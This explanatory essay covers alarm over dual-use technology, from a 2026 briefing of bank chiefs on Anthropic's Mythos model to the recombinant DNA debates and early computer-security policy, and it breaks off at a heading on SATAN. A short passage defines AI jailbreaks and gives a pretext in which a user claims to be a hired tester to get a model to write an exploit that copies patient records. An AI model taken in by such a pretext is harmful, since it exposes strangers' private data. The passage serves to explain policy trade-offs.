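# Public and government alarm over the misuse of AI models: how it arises, how policy responds and what earlier cases show

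## What dual use means and how an issue suddenly reaches government

On 7 April 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of several of the country's largest banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the subject was Mythos, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, had released only to a small group of companies. Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to prepare for possible attacks using Mythos or similar later models.

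Regulators were already worried about cyberattacks on banks and had for some years required banks to hold some capital against them. Concern rose faster in April, when two of the most senior financial officials in the country briefed chief executives about Anthropic's model in the same week that the company announced it. An alarm is a fast rise like this in public or official concern about a possible misuse, whether or not harm has occurred. Earlier alarms arose over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, computer break-ins in the 1980s, encryption in the 1990s and laboratory strains of bird flu in 2011. The questions about each are why it came when it did and what became of the measures that governments took.

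### Dual use, and a flaw in a dentist's website

Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Export law uses the term more narrowly, for items with both civilian and military uses. Even a kitchen knife meets the broad definition, so the label alone is little reason to restrict a technology. Governments have difficulty when the harm could be large and the harmful use draws on the same knowledge as the beneficial one, because rules against the harmful use then tend to restrict the beneficial one too.

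Software flaws are a clear example. Suppose a company sells booking software to ten thousand dental clinics. A patient who logs in sees a page whose web address ends in a number, say 1041. The software checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that record 1041 belongs to them. Anyone with an account can change the number to 1042 and read a stranger's dental history.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not allow. A short program that logs in, counts upward from 1 and saves every page is an *exploit*, a program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the company does not know about it, because the company has had zero days to fix it. The correction the company later releases is a *patch*, which here might be a single line of code that checks that the visitor owns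 the record.

A defender and a thief do the same work to find this flaw. They read the code or try addresses until they discover the missing check. If the finder tells the company, it can write a patch. Otherwise, records may be stolen from ten thousand clinics. The work differs after the discovery, because the company has to write the patch and every clinic has to install it, while a thief needs only one clinic that is slow to do so. Anyone can also compare the patched version with the old one to see where the check was missing. But the company has the source code and can search it before the software goes on sale, and once a clinic installs the patch, no thief can use the flaw there. Whether a tool for finding flaws helps defenders or attackers more therefore depends a good deal on who has it first and how fast patches are installed.

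A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past the model's safeguards, not those of the clinic's website. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and may add filters that block others. A model that refuses a plain request to copy strangers' dental records might comply when the user claims that the clinic has hired them to test its site. Sometimes the claim is true, and professional testers ask for much the same program as thieves do, so a safeguard strict enough to stop every thief will also block testers trying to find the flaw first.

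### Five accounts of sudden attention

Dual use explains why a technology could alarm a government, but not when it will. Many dual-use technologies exist for years before a minister hears of them, and social scientists have offered several accounts of what happens once a minister does.

The most widely used account of how an issue reaches government comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three streams that run through government at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should act on, perhaps because of a dramatic event or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue over them, often long before anyone in power asks for them. According to the summary in Brookings'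 *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement. The political stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government. A *policy window* is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a government can act. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

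In Kingdon's account, solutions come before problems. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another subject before anybody has had time to consider the options from scratch, so a proposal usually has to be ready beforehand. They add that most windows close unused. Kingdon's account therefore implies that a government that acts within days of an event will use a measure somebody had already drafted, and that advocates who miss the moment will have to wait for another. Kingdon said much less about what happens to a measure afterwards, because his book was about how subjects get onto the agenda. Others extended the idea to decisions, implementation and the ending of policies. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg trace that history in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, drawing on literature reviews that counted 645 articles applying the framework between 2000 and 2022.

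Most of those articles are case studies, and critics complained that many told stories instead of testing anything. The complaint has force, because once a law has passed, it is easy to claim that a window was open. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg proposed a stricter version, in which the agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, the streams are ready to join and an entrepreneur pushes. For a single case, the fairest check is probably whether the proposal existed on paper before the event.

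Twelve years before Kingdon's book, Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, had described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public is not.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, brings alarmed discovery, together with euphoric confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
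3. People come to realize that a real solution would cost a great deal, and that the arrangements causing the problem also benefit many of them.
4. Interest declines, as some people lose heart, some feel threatened and others grow bored. By then a newer issue is usually competing for attention.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a kind of twilight, with occasional returns of interest.

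Downs held that objective conditions are usually far worse in the first stage than by the time the public takes notice, so the date of an alarm is poor evidence of the size of the danger. He also held that institutions and programmes founded during the second stage almost always persist, and that a problem that has been through the cycle receives more attention on average afterwards than one the public has never discovered.

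Downs relied on impression, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coded 2,071 changes in the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. They separated the founding of new bodies from the replacement of old ones and from abolition. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the height of public concern or just after it. Two thirds of all changes in environmental bodies, for example, fell in the 1970s and the first years of the 1980s. Where the periods before and after the peak decade could be compared, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Much of this later activity replaced existing bodies. In commerce, where the New Deal had founded many agencies, replacements rose from 38 per cent of changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

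This is decent support for the claim that attention creates institutions that outlast it, though general growth in the federal government would produce some of the same pattern, and a new office does not always mean a new policy. Counting by decade is also coarse for alarms that unfold in weeks. Downs's model may fit dual-use technology less well, because he had in mind long-standing domestic problems such as poverty and smog, from which a minority already suffers. If nobody has yet misused a technology, there may be no one suffering when the alarm begins. The third stage should apply better, since the people who would lose from strict controls on a dual-use technology include those who profit from its good uses.

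Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied *focusing events*, which are sudden, vivid events that draw public and official attention to a problem at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and argued that such events are rare and either do harm or point to greater harm to come. Because officials and the public learn of the event together, officials lose the chance to manage the news quietly, and groups that want change gain an argument. The effect varies, however. Many more scientists and engineers were ready to press for better policy on earthquakes than on hurricanes, and Birkland found that this affected what Congress did next.

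On this view, alarm should follow soon after an event and lead to policy change mainly when an organized group is ready to interpret the event. An encyclopedia article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, adds that policy change depends on attention to the failures the event revealed and on evidence that people learned from it. If officials respond without learning, the next event of the same kind would probably expose the same weaknesses.

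Neither Downs nor Birkland fully explains why a small accident sometimes causes an uproar while a large one gets little attention. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) addresses this question. Its main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Kasperson and his colleagues thought the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and brought stricter regulation and greater public opposition to the whole industry. Smoking and indoor radon aroused relatively little interest, although both were well-documented causes of death.

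In their explanation, information about the risk first passes through "stations" such as scientists, news media, agencies, campaigners and friends, each of which strengthens some parts of the message and drops others. Heavy coverage raises concern even when it is balanced. Public disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and words with strong associations do too. People then respond, and the most useful idea for understanding their response is *signal value*, or what an event appears to foretell. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands trains. A minor mishap at a nuclear reactor or a recombinant-DNA laboratory can cause great concern if people read it as a sign that nobody understands or controls the risk.

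The timing of alarm should therefore depend more on novelty and apparent loss of control than on the number of victims. Kasperson and colleagues expected the effects to spread afterwards to other firms and technologies, and into regulation and insurance. For example, when Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter. The drop included cheese from French producers who had at first been pleased by their rival's trouble.

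They called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it could ever predict a particular controversy. Its central idea is also awkward, because they denied that any "true" risk exists apart from the social response, yet saying that society amplified a risk requires a baseline to compare against. In practice that baseline has to be the technical assessment that experts gave at the time, which may turn out to be wrong.

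In the last account, an issue can reach government without a triggering event. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of security studies, argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone successfully presents it as one. A speaker with standing, usually a political leader or an official, declares that something valuable faces an existential threat and that the danger justifies measures outside the ordinary rules. This declaration is a "securitizing move", and it becomes *securitization* only if the relevant audience accepts it.

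In this account, the date of an alarm depends on who speaks and who listens. Facts can go unused for years until a minister raises them, and even then the minister may persuade nobody. Once the audience has agreed, exceptional powers and secrecy can outlast public interest, because they end only when somebody moves the issue back into ordinary politics. The three scholars generally preferred that return, since emergency treatment cuts off debate. Their account is hard to apply when officials only ask for voluntary help or hold a meeting, such as an urgent briefing for bankers, because neither step breaks ordinary rules.

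### What sets an alarm off

An alarm may begin with a *demonstration of capability*, in which someone shows that a harmful act is possible without committing it. The researcher who runs the dental exploit on a test copy of the software, with invented patients, does this. An alarm may also begin with a *warning by insiders*, in which people who build, fund or study a technology tell the public or the government that it is dangerous, or with *actual harm*, such as stolen records, a hospital unable to function or an infection.

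Harm, demonstrations and warnings give outsiders different evidence to check. Harm usually leaves victims and records. Others can repeat a demonstration if they have the details, but people who demonstrate a dual-use finding have good reason to withhold them. The credibility of a warning depends largely on the standing of the person who gives it. Kasperson and colleagues listed the resignation of regulators or company officials "in conscience" among the events with high signal value, because the public takes it to mean that managers are hiding the risk. A company's warning about its own product is harder to interpret, because it may reduce the company's sales and invite regulation but also advertises how powerful the product is.

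The five accounts differ on how much each of these triggers matters. Birkland's work suggests that the strongest response will follow actual harm. If Kasperson and colleagues are right, an unexpected demonstration can have as much effect as a familiar kind of harm. Warnings matter most in the Copenhagen School's account, provided they come from someone the audience will believe. For Kingdon, the trigger matters less than whether a usable proposal is ready when it comes.

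Real cases combine these triggers. In April 2026 Anthropic both ran the tests and gave the warning. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) reports that the company also held the model back out of concern that it could expose previously unknown vulnerabilities. In such cases, it helps to ask which evidence officials had when they acted and whether anyone had yet been harmed.

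## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1979

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often from different species. At the time, the technique had harmed nobody and no experiment had shown that it could. Scientists in the field raised the alarm first, and they feared an accident more than deliberate misuse. The federal government had nearly finished writing safety rules by the time the loudest public dispute began.

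### Gene splicing and bacteria in the gut

Gene splicing depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at specific sequences. One, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it can join. A typical experiment uses a *plasmid*, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries separate from its chromosome. The researcher cuts the loop open, lets a piece of foreign DNA stick to the ends, seals the joints with a second enzyme and puts the loop into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, both daughter cells receive a copy of the loop.

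The foreign DNA is usually one gene or less in a cell with thousands of its own, as Talbot explained in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Researchers could now make many copies of a gene and work out its structure. Within a few years, they had bacteria producing insulin and growth hormone.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the main fear to 1971. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the dispute. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human intestine. On 28 June the microbiologist Robert Pollack, who had heard of the plan through one of Berg's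 students, telephoned Berg to object. If the altered bacteria settled in a laboratory worker's gut, they might pass the tumour virus's genes to other bacteria there, which could spread to other people and perhaps give some of them cancer.

Some evidence already weighed against the worst fears about SV40 itself. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and experts at a conference that Berg organized in January 1973 knew of no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received them. But nobody had tested what the virus's genes would do inside gut bacteria, and Berg had postponed that part of the experiment in the autumn of 1971.

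### From a conference vote to federal guidelines

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids that the enzyme EcoRI could splice DNA of different origins. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had already used it to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned the academy's president that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem but did not ask for a pause in the research.

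The academy turned to Berg, whose committee went further. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), published on 26 July, the committee asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had attempted nothing similar since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.

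The conference met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 150 molecular biologists from the United States and 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported agreement that most of the work should resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Precautions would be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, would still have to wait.

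The most original proposal at Asilomar was *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Cabinets and airlocks fail if someone is careless, but bacteria that need nutrients found only in the laboratory will probably die if they escape.

NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference and agreed on draft guidelines in December 1975. NIH could have issued them without consulting the public, but Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented. He released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH noted in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

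### How the guidelines worked

Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* had two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, set out both scales:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice in microbiology |
| P2 | Extra precautions, including safety cabinets for some procedures |
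| P3 | Air pressure kept below that of the surrounding building |
| P4 | An isolated facility designed for maximum containment |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened strain and plasmid or virus, with at most about one in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose safety tests in animals had confirmed |

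Suppose a researcher wanted to study a bird gene. The quickest method was a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all the bird's DNA and inserting the mixed fragments into bacteria. Nobody knew at first what the fragments contained, so the experiment required P3 and EK2 containment. If the researcher first purified the desired fragment to 99 per cent and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, one of the two ratings could drop by a step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

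A shotgun experiment with primate DNA required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, because primate tissue was more likely to harbour viruses that infect people. NIH had certified no EK3 system by January 1977, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do such experiments.

The scales gave researchers a clear answer, but the estimates behind them were largely guesses. Fredrickson joked in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The guidelines bound only scientists who worked for NIH or received its funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies could still ignore them.

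### Cambridge holds a hearing

On the day Fredrickson released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory, and a local weekly had covered the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was a longtime enemy of the university. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were not scientists, and warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein".

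Councillors asked whether the risk was zero, and scientists answered with probabilities. People who had just lived through Watergate and the exposure of the Tuskegee study reacted badly to these answers, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Bob Neer, a resident who later helped to write local rules for companies, told the newspaper that many people took the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt. The pause had what Kasperson and colleagues called signal value. It was meant to reassure, but to people outside the field it was also the best evidence that the work was dangerous.

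On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. Experiments with lower ratings continued. This seemed backwards to the Boston group Science for the People, which argued in *Current Opinion* (1976) that the ratings rested on a subjective ranking of organisms. If the ranking was wrong, the supposedly safer experiments might be riskier for the city because they had so little physical containment.

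The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed local residents, including a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun, a structural engineer and a physician. In a memorandum for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had not chosen experts because scientists were divided over the hazards and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because he thought they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

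The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. On 7 February 1977 the council defeated Vellucci's amendment for a total ban, then passed the ordinance 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required at least EK2 bacteria for P3 experiments and banned any experiment rated more hazardous. Laboratories had to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close the laboratory. If NIH later lowered an experiment's rating, a new city biohazards committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

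The council had a usable proposal because NIH had spent more than a year preparing one, which fits Kingdon's view that solutions usually exist before a policy window opens. But the residents changed who applied the rules. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a 2025 history of the debate in Boston, Cambridge turned a question of national research policy into one of urban public health. Ann Arbor, Michigan, had tried to regulate the research earlier, and several other cities, New York State and Maryland later made the NIH guidelines mandatory.

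### Why Congress passed nothing

Many people in Washington also expected a law. A federal committee concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all private research. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills by Fredrickson's count, or 16 by Talbot's. More than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

One reason was that supporters of legislation disagreed about what it should do. Some wanted a federal law to override stricter local rules such as Cambridge's, while others fought to protect them. Scientists also began to lobby hard after February 1977, when NIH showed their leaders draft bills with heavy penalties. James Watson had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium but came to regret it and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, another recent history.

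Meanwhile, the estimated danger was shrinking. In June 1977, NIH convened specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about *E. coli*. They agreed that the K-12 strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. K-12 rarely multiplies in the intestine. The plasmids that the guidelines allowed could not transfer themselves to other bacteria and could be carried across only by an unlikely sequence of events.

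Much of this was known before 1976. Fredrickson conceded that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted experts on infection, who had a better idea of how improbable an epidemic was. The early estimates were therefore high partly because specialists in the wrong field had made them. Opponents could fairly reply that the experts at Falmouth had reached a consensus but had not measured the risk. NIH did not propose its full programme of risk experiments until April 1979, after it had relaxed the rules.

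NIH took far longer to relax its guidelines than the science required. Its advisers began revising them in January 1977, but the original guidelines included no procedure for changing them. NIH held two more public hearings and defended two lawsuits, one of which sought to stop a study designed to measure the risk. The new version took effect on 2 January 1979. It exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and included a procedure for further changes, which NIH then made about every three months. The government also added more non-scientists to the advisory committee and required every local safety committee to include at least two outsiders. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers over companies, which weakened the case for a new law.

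By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot knew of no actual hazard. Strict containment might explain the good safety record of the first few years, but not the record after NIH exempted so many experiments.

### Was it a success for self-regulation?

In the usual account, scientists noticed a possible danger, stopped, agreed on precautions and relaxed them as evidence came in. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives this account and credits the scientists' caution with calming the public. Much of this is true. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, and guidelines were easier to correct than a statute would have been.

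But the library is wrong to state that none of the proposed federal, state or local controls became law, because Cambridge passed an ordinance. Outside pressure also reinforced the scientists' self-regulation. NIH could withhold their grants, and the threat of legislation gave them a strong reason to cooperate. The ordinance did not drive the work out of Cambridge. Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold city permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that local experience of oversight helped attract companies.

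Critics object more to what the scientists left out. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that leading biologists had narrowed a question about the uses of genetic engineering to a technical one about laboratory safety, which they were best placed to answer. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, in *Remembering the Future* (2015), added that people who cite Asilomar as a model tend to accept its assumption that scientists should decide which risks deserve public discussion.

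People raised similar objections at the time. Science for the People wanted a moratorium that also covered biological warfare research and lasted until the public had a say. Others asked whether moving genes between species was ethical and whether it would lead to the genetic engineering of people. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH had a conflict of interest because it would be regulating research it paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

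The critics are right that the Asilomar participants discussed how to do the research safely and hardly considered whether to do it or who might abuse it. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days. However, containment offers no protection against someone who means to release the organism, and it does not settle whether to publish a dangerous method. Publication became the main dispute when influenza researchers declared their own moratorium in 2012.

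The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 covered both biological weapons and artificial intelligence. Cambridge held a town hall meeting on AI the same year. Lipson advises scientists who face a worried public to start with the information and not to assume that people would rather not know.

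## Computer break-ins, 1983 to 1995

Computer scientists had less success than biologists in raising alarm about their own research. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, warned that a skilled intruder could break into a shared network and browse its files. The Defense Department was about to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The project's chief scientist begged not to have to add security requirements, as the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory*. Until 1983 the subject mostly stayed among specialists. After that, a film, a runaway program and a free testing tool each caused alarm about break-ins.

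### A film at Camp David

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games telephones a military computer by accident and nearly starts a nuclear war. Real hackers used his method, which they called "demon-dialing". A computer rings every number in an area code and records which ones another computer answers, so that the hacker can call them back later. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that the military would connect such a machine to ordinary telephone lines, so they asked Ware. He told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends.

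The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. Lasker, whose parents had often hosted the Reagans for dinner, arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan, as he recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), the best-known account of what followed, draws on interviews and papers from the Reagan Library. On 8 June, at a meeting about nuclear arms, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In Kaplan's account, the question led to fifteen months of studies and then to NSDD-145, a directive on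 computer security that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, supported only part of this story. He told MEL Magazine that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress. But Weinberg remembered it as a film about the danger of nuclear weapons, and he thought Reagan watched films to be entertained.

In September 1983 a CIA official attached a note to a draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wrote the draft. Kaplan names Donald Latham,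 the Pentagon official who had supplied Vessey's answer, as the directive's main author. Latham may have overseen the work, but the note mentions neither him nor the film.

The NSA's declassified official history, *American Cryptology Book IV*, attributes the directive to Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy and fear that someone would break into American computers. It also lists the exposure of the Walker spy ring, which cannot be right, because John Walker was arrested in May 1985, after the directive was issued. The history also records government work on computer security before the film. In 1972 testers took control of a Defense Intelligence Agency system from a remote terminal, and in January 1981 the Pentagon opened a computer security centre.

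The directive nearly left out computers. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* objected that the draft would severely curtail the work of the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, and questioned whether the military could lawfully take over that work. The CIA's deputy director then got a version that covered only communications. The NSA put computers back in February 1984, according to CIA correspondence (1983) that runs into that year. If Reagan's question had been the main reason for the directive, officials would probably have decided sooner whether it should cover computers.

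The film probably helped by interesting a president in an obscure subject. The timing also fits Kaplan's account, since the group met less than three months after Reagan's question. However, the group already had an older directive to revise and an agency ready with a draft, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

### The NSA and civilian computers

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) made the NSA's director the "national manager" for computer security. He could approve security standards and, after telling the department concerned, examine government computers for weaknesses. The 1983 draft would also have let him decide which standards the Bureau of Standards could issue, but the signed version gave that decision to a steering group of cabinet members and other senior officials.

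Under the directive, the government could only encourage, advise and assist private companies, so Kaplan overstates its reach when he writes that it would have put business and personal computers under the NSA's gaze. But the directive did cover unclassified government information that officials considered sensitive, a category with no obvious limit. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government* (1986) set rules for this information. The committee that was to run the policy did meet, contrary to MEL Magazine's claim that privacy concerns stopped the government from forming it. According to the NSA's history, the agency dominated the committee and housed its staff.

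Many in Congress distrusted military control of civilian computing, and the Commerce Department wanted its authority back. The dispute was over who should be in charge, and few people doubted the need for better security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) found that the directive already addressed much of the purpose of a bill meant to replace it.

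Congress passed the bill, which Representative Jack Brooks of Texas had promoted, as the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act ended the NSA's authority over civilian systems after about three years and left it responsible for national security systems. The Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over civilian systems, but it lacked expertise, so the NSA remained an influential adviser. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised version of the directive on 5 July 1990, and the National Security Council (1992) released part of it after a freedom-of-information request. NIST still sets security standards for civilian agencies.

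### The 414s and the first computer crime laws

By the time deGraffenreid's group met, a real case resembling the film was in the news. The 414s were young men from Milwaukee who named their group after the local area code. Federal authorities were investigating seven of them, aged 15 to 22, for breaking into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, according to Time's *The 414 Gang Strikes Again*. They had also entered a computer at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Neal Patrick, who was 17, became the group's public face, according to Orlando's *The Story of the 414s* (2020). Asked at a congressional hearing when he had understood the ethical side of what he was doing, he said it was "when the FBI was at my door" (Associated Press, 2015).

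These break-ins make it hard to isolate the effect of *WarGames*. According to the essay *Is this a game, or is it real?*, Stephanie Schulte, who studied the film's reception, found that every major American news organization asked officials whether the plot could happen. The 414s' break-ins then made the question much harder to dismiss. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips of the film and heard it described as realistic.

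Again, the proposals came before the publicity. A House subcommittee had already held a hearing on a computer crime bill in September 1982 (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act*, 1984). House members introduced six more bills in 1983, according to *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos. In October 1984, Congress passed the first federal computer crime law, which made it a crime to enter a computer without authorization to obtain national security secrets or certain financial records, or to tamper with a government computer. Supporters could not measure how much computer crime there was, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, but a House report predicted that it would grow enormously.

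The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main federal law on hacking, extended federal law to more computers and added offences such as fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords. Publicity about teenage hackers may have distorted priorities, because dishonest employees with authorized access were a greater risk. Still, a law against unauthorized access needed no new agency and threatened few organized interests, and it outlasted the NSA's authority over civilian systems.

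### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads on its own, onto the internet. Many people at the time called it a virus. It entered computers through flaws in common software and by guessing weak passwords, then looked for other machines to infect, but it did not delete files.

Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so each new copy checked whether the computer already had one and normally stopped if it did. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a clean computer give the same answer as an infected one, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. Extra copies built up on infected computers, and each went on to attack others. People noticed the worm because it slowed machines until they were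 useless.

The worm disrupted most of the country's major research centres, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989). University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It took up staff and computer time but did no permanent damage.

Most accounts put the number of infected computers at about 6,000, but nobody counted them. The figure came from an estimate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the worm had infected about a tenth of the computers there. Applying that fraction to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet gave 6,000. However, the worm could run on only certain kinds of machine, and MIT may have had more of them than other places. The GAO report also gives a lower estimate, of 1,000 to 3,000, from a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network. The total was probably in the thousands, but any more exact figure is a guess.

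The auditors worried most about how much worse the incident could have been. GAO concluded that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage and exposed sensitive information. The incident had what Kasperson and colleagues called signal value, because a program whose author apparently meant no damage had stopped much of the research network, and a hostile one could presumably do more.

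Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and wrote fixes, but some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and could not receive the fixes by email. No organization was responsible for the security of the whole internet. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, which had paid for the ARPANET, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, later called the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff took reports of break-ins and flaws, put victims in touch with people who could help, and published warnings with repair instructions.

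CERT could not order anyone to install a fix, which limited what it could achieve but also meant that it needed no statute and took no authority from another agency. Birkland's work on disasters suggests another reason it was set up so quickly. The experts who wanted better coordination had just spent two days repairing the network and knew what they had lacked. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reports that a GAO official told Congress security had improved between the worm and July 1989, though GAO still considered the network open to attack.

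Prosecutors charged Morris under the 1986 Act, and a jury convicted him in 1990. He received probation, community service and a fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction because the law required prosecutors to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorization, not that he meant to damage them.

### SATAN

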